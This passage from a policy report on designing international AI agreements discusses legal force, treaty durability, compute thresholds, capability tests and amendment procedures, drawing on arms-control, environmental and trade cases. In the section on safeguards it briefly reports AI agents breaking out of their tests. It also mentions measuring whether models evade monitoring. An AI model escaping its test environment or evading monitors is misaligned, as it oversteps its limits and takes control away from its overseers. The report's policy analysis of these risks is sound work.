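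In September 2025 Russia proposed that it and the United States keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that the United States did not respond, although Trump had told a reporter that the proposal sounded like a good idea. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called that day for a new and better treaty, and his press secretary said she knew of no temporary arrangement to keep the old limits, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations that month. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentioned reports that the two sides had agreed to keep talking, but said both seemed poised to deploy more weapons. The treaty's legal force had not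 kept inspections going, but when it ended, the two sides lost an agreed number against which each could judge the other.

### The North Sea declarations

The best-known evidence against making commitments legally binding comes from the North Sea. Two conventions from the 1970s already bound the surrounding states to control dumping and pollution from land. From 1984, their ministers also held conferences that ended in non-binding political declarations. At the second, in London in 1987, they promised to halve the nutrients and hazardous substances entering vulnerable parts of the sea between 1985 and 1995.

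*The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, examined these declarations among 14 case studies. In a later book, *Global Warming Gridlock*, Victor writes that binding and non-binding rules operated side by side in the North Sea, the Baltic and European acid rain control, and that "the nonbinding rules proved much more effective" (quoted in a 2011 blog post, *Binding vs. non-binding treaties*). Governments complied almost perfectly with the binding rules and much less well with the non-binding ones, but they had promised so much more in the non-binding texts that they still did more under them.

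The record of binding environmental treaties supports the first half of this argument. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, describes a 1985 protocol that required a 30% cut in sulphur emissions from 1980 levels within eight years. Several countries met the target almost as soon as they signed because they were already regulating sulphur to clean up their cities. The United States led negotiations on a 1972 treaty against dumping radioactive waste at sea after passing its own law against the practice.

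Victor argues that the declarations were more ambitious because governments promise more when the penalties for falling short are small. Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, agree that ambitious goals come more easily in political texts, but doubt that explanation. In their cases, which include the North Sea and air pollution, flexibility about who took part and which industries the texts covered mattered more than worries about the cost of complying or the wish to avoid ratification.

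If Victor is right, governments will promise less on frontier models when their promises are legally binding. Skjærseth and colleagues' explanation implies that a few willing countries could write a treaty as demanding as any declaration if they did not have to wait for reluctant ones. Their explanation seems more useful because negotiators can act on it without giving up legal force.

The declarations also left room for evasion. The costly duties on nutrients applied only to waters flowing into sensitive areas, and each government decided which of its waters were sensitive. Norway's parliament designated the country's whole coast, according to *Compliance with Environmental Treaties*, while Britain decided that its North Sea coast had no such areas. Britain could therefore support the programme at little cost. In OSPAR's *Gothenburg Declaration* (2006), the ministers reported only "positive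 signs" that inputs had fallen, and nutrient levels in the sea had not yet dropped.

The declarations did not work alone, either. Skjærseth (2006), in *Protecting the North-East Atlantic*, found that the conferences sped up decisions in the EU and in the body that runs the binding conventions. Skjærseth and colleagues still found that hard law had an advantage when governments had to implement their agreements, partly because officials prepare binding rules more thoroughly. The advantage disappears if negotiators weaken the targets to get the text adopted. Part of the advantage comes from intrusive verification, which governments can attach to a political commitment too.

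Research on another pollutant, nitrogen oxides, helps separate the effect of legal force from that of enforcement. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compares how emissions changed under an EU directive and under the UN's Sofia Protocol. The directive cut emissions more, and the protocol's apparent effect came from overlapping EU rules. Although the study calls the protocol "soft", it is a treaty that has been in force since 1991. Both the directive and the protocol were law, so legal status cannot explain the difference. The study attributes it to the EU's capacity to enforce its rules.

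The blog post that quotes Victor raises an objection he would need to answer before his finding could be applied to AI. Ambitious political promises may work when most parties want to do more and fear only the penalty for overpromising, but they should work less well when some parties would rather do little and benefit from everyone else's restraint. North Sea governments had voters who wanted cleaner beaches, and none of them could win a race by polluting, whereas a country might win the AI race by ignoring a limit on training.

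### Bound tariffs and the Bogor goals

In 1994, at Bogor in Indonesia, the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) set a non-binding goal of free and open trade by 2010 for their richer economies and by 2020 for the rest. They did not define "free and open". The members' average tariff fell from about 14% in 1994 to about 5% 25 years later, but APEC was only partly responsible. Many members were cutting tariffs for their own reasons, and others did so under WTO agreements or, like China, to join the WTO.

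APEC members resisted voluntary tariff cuts that would have hurt them. In 1997 they chose a group of industries to open to trade early, but Japan refused to open its markets for fish and forest products, and in 1998 the members handed the tariff negotiations to the WTO. In 2012 they made a more exact promise, to cut tariffs on 54 environmental products to 5% or less by the end of 2015. Most members did so roughly on time, although many of those tariffs were already low.

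A WTO member accepts a legal maximum for each tariff it binds. It may charge less, but to exceed the maximum it must offer compensation or risk authorised retaliation. Many developing countries have maximums far above what they charge, so the binding limits later increases but did not lower those tariffs. Governments rarely broke their maximums during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. This is limited evidence that the law restrained them, because many could have raised tariffs a long way without a breach, and most chose not to.

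In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners well above its bound rates, the maximums it had agreed to at the WTO. By then the WTO's appeals body had been unable to hear cases for more than five years, because Washington had blocked the appointment of its judges. Countries had complied better with bound tariffs before then, but there had always been a court to hear disputes, so we cannot tell from that record what legal obligation would have achieved alone.

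APEC was most useful as a place to prepare binding deals. In November 1996, its leaders endorsed an agreement to abolish tariffs on computers and other information technology, and WTO members concluded one the next month. As in the North Sea, a political forum helped to build support for commitments that a legal forum then made binding.

### AI promises and changes of leader

Legal force added little in these cases when the parties already wanted to act, as with the nuclear withdrawals of 1991. It also did not replace enforcement or inspection, as the nitrogen protocol and the last years of New START show. The strongest remaining argument for legal force is that a new leader can change AI policy overnight. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

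How long a commitment lasts depends less on whether it is law than on how many people must agree to end it. Biden's executive order on AI had the force of law inside the United States, but a president could cancel it alone.

| Form of an American promise on AI | Who can end it |
|---|---|
| A company's safety policy | The company |
| A political commitment to another government | The president |
| An executive order | The president |
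| A treaty | In practice the president, usually after a notice period |
| An act of Congress | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses |

A treaty is only slightly harder for a president to end than a political commitment. The treaty's obligations last much longer if Congress also passes a law to carry them out, because a president who leaves the treaty cannot repeal the law without Congress. Such a law would also bind a company that later changed its strategy, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. Congress can pass the same kind of law to carry out a political commitment, as it did for the diamond scheme. An administration that cannot get 67 Senate votes for an AI treaty might still make a durable promise by combining ordinary legislation with a political commitment that refers to it. Other governments would have no legal claim if Congress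 later repealed the law, but the debate over repeal would at least give them warning.

Small differences in durability add up over time. Suppose that each new leader, in either of two countries, has a 40% chance of dropping a political commitment and a 20% chance of leaving a treaty (the numbers are invented). The political commitment then has a 60% chance of surviving one change of leader and a 22% chance of surviving three, compared with 80% and 51% for the treaty. This difference hardly matters for a promise about a test that will be obsolete before the next election. It matters much more for a duty to report the theft of a model's weights, which governments will want for as long as such models exist.

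The calculation assumes that leaving a treaty is harder in both countries, which is doubtful for the United States and China. China's courts and legislature answer to the Communist Party, so ratification there would reveal little about independent support, and nobody could use a Chinese court to hold the leadership to its word. A Chinese signature would therefore give American negotiators less assurance than its legal form suggests. Chinese negotiators also have reason to discount an American signature, because they have watched the United States abandon the Iran deal and leave ratified treaties. A treaty would still settle exactly what each country had promised and deny both the excuse that Russia used in 2004, but each would need other reasons to believe that the other would keep its promise.

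## How precise rules age when technology changes

A treaty settles what each country has promised only if its wording is exact. If the Iran deal had banned "excessive" stocks of heavy water instead of setting a limit in tonnes, Iran could have called its stock reasonable, perhaps sincerely. A numerical limit makes a breach easier to prove.

An exact rule applies only to what its drafters chose to measure. As technology changes, the rule leaves out more, which gives a party that wants an advantage more ways to gain one without breaking the rule.

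### Cruisers and warheads

Five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to stop a race to build battleships. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. It also capped total carrier tonnage but did not limit the number of smaller warships a navy could build.

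The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships largely worked. The parties scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and built almost no new battleships until the mid-1930s. But all five navies began building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the most powerful ships that the treaty didn't count as capital ships, and this became the standard design. Japan cheated on the tonnage of some of its cruisers, but most of this building was legal.

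A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the United States to 18 heavy cruisers, Britain to 15 and Japan to 12. It classed a cruiser as heavy if its guns were larger than 6.1 inches. Japan then built four cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, and replaced those guns with 8-inch ones after it left the treaty system.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, SALT I, had a similar gap. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union had about 1,600. The agreement capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellite photographs could show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads a missile carried.

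The agreement let both sides modernise their missiles, and the newest ones carried several warheads that could each hit a different target. By the late 1970s, the United States had deployed 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each. That put roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers, all within the limits. The Soviet Union followed, eventually putting ten warheads on each of its 308 heaviest missiles. The two countries did not cap their total long-range warheads by treaty until START I, signed in 1991.

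SALT I did not cause all of this growth in warheads, because the United States had started deploying Minuteman III two years before signing. But once the agreement fixed the number of launchers, adding warheads was the obvious way to get more from each one. The negotiators had limited launchers, which they could verify, but the number of launchers was a poor measure of how much damage each side could do.

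### A general ban with lists attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, handles new technology better. It bans all toxic chemicals and their ingredients unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Three lists, called schedules, name particular chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. The lists do not define what is illegal, so a chemical on none of them is still a chemical weapon if someone means to poison people with it.

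In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok family in secret from the 1970s, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not include the agent. Using it was still illegal, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. In November 2019 the parties agreed to add Novichok-type agents to the strictest schedule, their first addition to the lists, and the change took effect in June 2020.

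Under the naval treaty, by contrast, a ship just outside the definition of a capital ship was allowed. The chemical treaty's general ban covers what the drafters failed to foresee, while its lists give inspectors something exact to check. But the lists can be slow to change. Western governments had known about Novichoks since the 1990s, more than twenty years before the treaty listed them. The general ban depends on purpose, which is hard to prove, since a government with a warehouse of chlorine can say it is for treating water.

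### Compute thresholds

Many rules for frontier AI use a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the reasons for using compute. More compute tends to produce more capable models. Outsiders can detect and measure compute because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. A developer also knows roughly how much it will use before training starts.

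The thresholds differ widely. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 training operations. President Biden's 2023 order, California's SB 53 and an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed all use 10^26. Most drafts for international agreements set lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list proposals at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25, the lowest of which is a hundred-thousandth of the American figure. Some drafts add a second threshold, above which only an international laboratory could build models, or a third, above which nobody could.

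All these numbers lose their meaning as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C operations today, then after t years it takes

C ÷ 6^t

At that rate, the requirement falls tenfold in about 15 months and about 1,300-fold in four years. If the first model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen takes 10^26 operations to train, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10^25 about 15 months later. After four years, the developer would need about 8 × 10^22, which is below every threshold just mentioned except the strictest.

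A treaty would have to lower its threshold often to keep pace. At a sixfold annual gain, a threshold is off by a factor of two within five months and by a factor of six after a year. One draft treaty in the review would have the parties meet at least once a year to revise the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on AI governance, suggest revising it as often as every couple of months.

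### How fast the thresholds decay

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds on its own, because Meta had trained the models within each family in the same way but at several sizes. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods and data. But estimates from the three families ranged from about fourfold to twentyfold a year, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

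Other work points to slower progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports on small language models trained using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient over six years, or 1.9 times per year.

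| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Fall after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7× | 53 months | 8-fold |
| Patel and Han, small language models | 1.9× | 44 months | 13-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 15 months | 1,300-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, top of range | 50× | 7 months | 6-million-fold |

Even without the last row, which is not a forecast, the rates in the table imply very different treaties. A conference every two or three years could keep a threshold roughly accurate at 1.9-fold a year, but not at sixfold.

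Part of the disagreement may come from scale. Patel and Han studied only pretraining and used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the American threshold. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones, so the small experiments may understate progress at the frontier. The same effect would make the low thresholds in treaty drafts become outdated more slowly than the high ones in American law.

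Outdated compute thresholds are already a practical problem. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. When Biden's order adopted the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, no released model was thought to have reached it. Three years later, a leading developer was building far more capable models below it. SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model, so most of the 2026 Claude models fall outside the definition. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to the models below it.

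On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the news bad for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored computing clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models probably used more than 10^26 operations, and that what matters is how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. That is right, but it only postpones the problem, because those capabilities will need less compute next year.

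### Pressure in both directions

Fixed thresholds also catch too many models, because developers keep buying more chips and more models cross any given threshold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded from its own forecasts that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising their thresholds.

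David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made a political version of this complaint on 30 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objected that a proposed American threshold of 10^25 operations was about one-hundredth of the compute used for leading models and would burden smaller developers. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the comparison, because a model trained with less than 10^26 operations used less than ten times the threshold.

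Regulators concerned about paperwork will want to raise the compute threshold, while those more concerned about pathogens will want to lower it. The threshold could instead be set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. That would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a dangerous model could stop being covered just because someone trained a larger one.

Compute thresholds are probably best used as *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends, to decide which models regulators should look at more closely, with the choice of safeguards left to evaluations and risk assessments. A treaty that uses compute this way should err towards a low threshold. Developers would then have to notify a regulator about some harmless models, but that is tolerable, whereas a threshold set too high would still let a dangerous model escape attention.

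### Measuring results instead of inputs

One alternative is to measure how well training has worked. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. More efficient training would not undermine such a limit, because the limit would apply at the same loss however little compute a model took to reach it.

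Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital gives his figures. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a lower index score, 137 against 149. The comparisons are rough, because the companies measure loss on different text and the models took the tests under different conditions.

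Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. This would repeat the cruiser problem. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building the next model.

A capability threshold depends on what a model is shown to be able to do. A treaty might, for example, require extra safeguards for any model that lets people with no training in biology complete most of the steps in making a pathogen. A rule like this ages slowly because it applies whether a model needed 10^26 operations to reach that level or only 10^23. Its main weakness is that it can be hard to prove a model has reached the threshold.

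A capability threshold gives less warning than a compute threshold because nobody can test a model before it exists. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording prompts can change scores significantly. A government that wants to keep its national champion's model under the threshold could therefore test it half-heartedly. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Tests also go out of date. According to Ho and colleagues, within years or even months most benchmarks become too easy to show differences between models.

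Even an honest test may not show whether a model is dangerous. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, points out that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. He suggests designing tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial in which some novices get help from the model and others do not. Such a trial could provide strong evidence of a breach, but like Anthropic's longer laboratory studies, it might not finish until more powerful models were available.

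When tests are inconclusive, the burden of proof decides the outcome. If a treaty restricts only models that someone has shown to be dangerous, a developer can release one whose results are unclear. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted the treaty with the strictest compute threshold, want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. Under that rule, the same unclear results would block the release. How a treaty assigns the burden of proof may matter more than where it sets the threshold.

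### "Adequate safeguards"

Lawyers distinguish rules, which state in advance exactly what is required, from standards, which leave the details to whoever applies them later. A duty to maintain "adequate safeguards" is a standard, and it hardly ages. A list of safeguards written in 2023 would probably have included filters for questions about pathogens, but it might not have mentioned keeping AI agents from breaking out of their tests. Models broke out dozens of times before November 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The standard would have covered those escapes without being amended.

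But someone with authority has to decide what the words require, as with a duty of "adequate" testing. One draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues review would prohibit systems of unacceptable risk until "adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". Two governments could sign that text and still disagree about whether such mechanisms already exist.

SB 53 is a compromise in which the law sets a broad duty and each company writes its own detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach because companies have most of the technical knowledge, and legislators who fix the details too early may entrench rules that don't work. Meanwhile, the law produces evidence for better rules, and government bodies can check companies' claims.

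California's government has already lost some confidence in this compromise. On 18 November 2026, less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, it published recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards for all developers. These are only proposals, but they suggest that a standard can be a good starting point even if regulators need exact rules once they have seen what goes wrong.

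### Putting a dangerous AI into words

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares several existing laws and observes that they are more alike in what they require of developers than in which models they cover. They differ on coverage partly because "dangerous AI" is hard to define.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose, a test that works poorly for frontier AI. A nerve agent has few peaceful uses, so a large stock of it is good evidence of hostile intent. But an AI model can help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist, and its developer may intend only the first use. A model that escapes human control may also do harm that nobody intended.

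Defining danger by its results avoids this problem but requires regulators to predict those results. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 concerns risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anyone can check those numbers after a disaster, but two competent regulators estimating beforehand how likely a model is to contribute to one may differ by a factor of a hundred.

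Definitions based on behaviour leave gaps too. California's recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which they describe as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Under that wording, a company could automate almost all the work, keep one employee to approve each step, and claim the cap did not apply. A broader definition that covered any AI help with AI research would apply to every leading developer, since their engineers already use AI to write code.

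Another example is a clause that forbids the release of any model able to give a novice "substantial" help in making a biological weapon. The drafters would have to specify who counts as a novice, how long the novice may spend with the model and what the help is compared with. Many models might be covered if the comparison is with a search engine, but if it is with AI models already on the market, the clause weakens every time someone releases a more helpful one. The companies' exceptions for what competitors have released weaken their own rules in the same way.

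The EU's AI Act comes closest to the structure of the chemical treaty. Its general category is models with "high-impact capabilities", and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs there. A developer can argue that a model above that threshold does not belong, and the European Commission can include a smaller one on other evidence, such as its test results or number of users. A model like the Claude models Kaplan described could therefore fall below any compute threshold in the Act and still be covered. But this depends on the Commission's authority to decide, and no international body has that authority over American or Chinese models.

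## How agreements are amended, suspended and left

Where no international body can update a rule on its own authority, governments have to do it themselves, and a common objection to binding law on AI is that governments are too slow. The dates of six well-known treaties provide a rough test of this objection. Each treaty is timed from the first formal talks on its text, which makes some look faster than they were. For instance, governments had been discussing chemical weapons in Geneva since 1968.

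| Treaty | Talks began | Opened for signature | In force | Talks to signature | Signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 4 years 9 months | 2 months |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9 months | 15 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 12 years 10 months | 4 years 3 months |
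| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | 2 years 8 months | – |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 11 months | 10 months |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | April 2016 | November 2016 | 4 years 4 months | 6 months |

The Montreal Protocol and New START, the two treaties that reached signature in less than a year, both grew out of earlier ones. The Montreal negotiators could build on the Vienna ozone convention, and a few companies made most of the chemicals the protocol covered. New START had only two parties, who reused many of the definitions and inspection methods of START I, which was about to expire. The Partial Test Ban talks were stuck for years over how many inspections it would take to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. In July 1963 the negotiators left out underground tests and finished the text in under two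 weeks.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was slow to negotiate, partly because its drafters had to settle how inspectors would enter private chemical plants. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was fairly quick to negotiate, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. To take effect, the Paris Agreement needed only 55 parties that together produced 55% of emissions, and each country set its own target.

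Only a few countries have leading AI developers, which could make a treaty faster to negotiate. But there is no earlier treaty to copy, and negotiators may not be able to leave out the hardest question, how to verify compliance. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, points out that the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took more than ten years from the first UN discussions, and thinks states will probably not have that long with AI.

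New START took 21 months from the first talks to entry into force, and even that would be too slow for a treaty that fixes a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold chosen on the first day of talks would be more than twenty times too high when the treaty entered into force. So binding law can be quick enough to create a duty to test frontier models, but details such as the threshold have to be easy to change afterwards.

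The law of treaties lets governments agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in the 1990s. An AI treaty could require governments to report serious incidents from the day they sign, at least where their existing laws let them collect the information.

### Montreal's adjustments

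Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits without ratifying anything new. According to *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme, these changes are based on expert assessments. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the parties meet, and the parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the change, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after governments receive formal notice.

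An earlier version of the voting rule, also published by UNEP, required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave large consumers much more power to block a change.

The parties made substantial adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. They agreed the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) on 29 June, and these took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991. The changes of December 1995 also took eight months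 to take effect, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

An adjustment can change the controls only on chemicals that the protocol already lists. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties therefore needed the Kigali Amendment of October 2016 to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. The amendment took effect in January 2019, and in December 2025 Malta became only the 172nd country to ratify it, according to IIR's *Malta joins global effort against climate change*. UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* shows that it took until 2014 for all 197 parties to ratify the first four amendments, 24 years after the London meeting adopted the first.

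In a treaty on testing frontier models, the duty to test could go in the main text, with the compute threshold and the list of tests in an annex that the parties can adjust. Montreal's timetable would still be too slow for updating the threshold. It requires six months' notice before the meeting and eight months afterwards, and over those 14 months a sixfold annual gain would make the threshold eight times too high. A month's notice and a 60-day wait would be more suitable. The drafters should also let the parties add new kinds of danger by adjustment. Governments will be more reluctant to agree to this, since they would be accepting duties before knowing what they cover.

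The voting rule would also need care. If a change required a majority of the states with leading developers, and only the United States and China qualified, each would have a veto. They might refuse to join without one.

American law is a further obstacle. In 2006 a federal appeals court declined to treat a decision by the Montreal parties, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, as law that American courts can enforce, partly because giving an international body such power would raise serious constitutional questions. The parties' decision was not an adjustment, but a president who promised to follow an AI annex as it changed would still be wise to have Congress authorize this by statute.

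### Silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, speeds up amendments by counting silence as consent, a method called tacit acceptance. Under its previous method, governments adopted amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect because too few governments sent in their acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Amendments now generally take effect in 18 to 24 months.

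Under MARPOL, the IMO's treaty on pollution from ships, two-thirds of the parties voting must first adopt an amendment. The IMO explains that governments then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of world tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone except the governments that objected. A government outvoted under MARPOL can therefore opt out, whereas one outvoted under the Montreal adjustment procedure has to comply or leave the protocol.

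In April 2025 an IMO committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, a fuel standard for large ships combined with a charge on emissions above set limits, and planned to adopt it that October. The United States, which opposed the charge, had threatened the framework's supporters with port fees and visa restrictions. At the October meeting it also asked the committee to drop tacit acceptance for this amendment, so that two-thirds of the parties would have to accept it in writing. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that the American delegation described tacit acceptance as a tactic to "stifle debate", while most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep it. On the last day, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, which needed only a simple majority rather than the two-thirds required for adoption. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49 with 21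 abstentions, according to CIMAC, an engine industry association.

The framework has since lost support. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that talks in early September 2026 left it largely intact. By late November, however, several delegations were arguing that MARPOL's annex on air pollution could not contain compulsory payments, according to *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026). The IMO then used 4 December, the day it had reserved for the vote, for more negotiation.

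The meeting produced an outline of a weaker deal. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that a single path of targets would at first replace the framework's two tiers, and that shipping companies could invest in green projects, perhaps at a profit, instead of paying into a common fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing the matter at the expense of unity could make it harder to put the rules into practice later.

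The procedure still worked for other measures. In spring 2026 the same committee adopted a large zone of stricter air pollution limits in the north-east Atlantic. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Adopts World's Largest Emission Control Area and Other Issues at MPEC* reported that the amendment is due to enter into force in September 2027 and the limits to take effect a year later. Tacit acceptance shortens only the period after a vote, so it does not help a measure that cannot be adopted. It may even make the vote harder to win. Under the old method, an opponent could let an amendment pass and then quietly fail to ratify it. With tacit acceptance, a government that dislikes an amendment has to fight it early, because opting out is worth little to a shipping nation whose vessels face inspection in foreign ports.

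Tacit acceptance would suit routine changes to an AI treaty, such as replacing a test that every new model now passes. The parties' testing institutes could propose a replacement that takes effect after 90 days unless a third of governments object. Copying the tonnage rule would be riskier because the United States probably has more than half of the world's computing power for AI, whereas merchant ships are registered in many countries. If the owners of half the computing power could block a change, the United States would probably have a veto. A change that might stop a leading company from releasing its next model would meet the same kind of resistance as the carbon charge, whatever the procedure.

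### Frameworks and protocols

A framework convention sets out general duties and creates a regular meeting of the parties, who add exact rules later in separate treaties called protocols. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol only two years after the Vienna convention on ozone. Progress on climate was much slower. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for rich countries, in 1997, but the protocol took effect only in 2005. A framework gives negotiators a place to meet and a body of agreed facts, but no reason to agree on rules. A government can also cite its membership as proof that it is already acting.

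Governments can reduce this risk by attaching protocols from the start. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened with three, and a state had to accept at least two to join. This kind of treaty can ban a weapon before armies use it widely, as the parties did with blinding lasers in a protocol added in 1995. But the parties decide by consensus, and their talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, had produced no protocol by the end of 2025.

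A bare framework agreement on frontier AI would add little to the Council of Europe's convention. A better version would open for signature together with a protocol on reporting incidents, which would place little burden on governments, and would set a date for finishing a second protocol, on testing. It should also let the parties adopt protocols by majority vote, since a protocol binds only the states that ratify it.

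### Expiry and review dates

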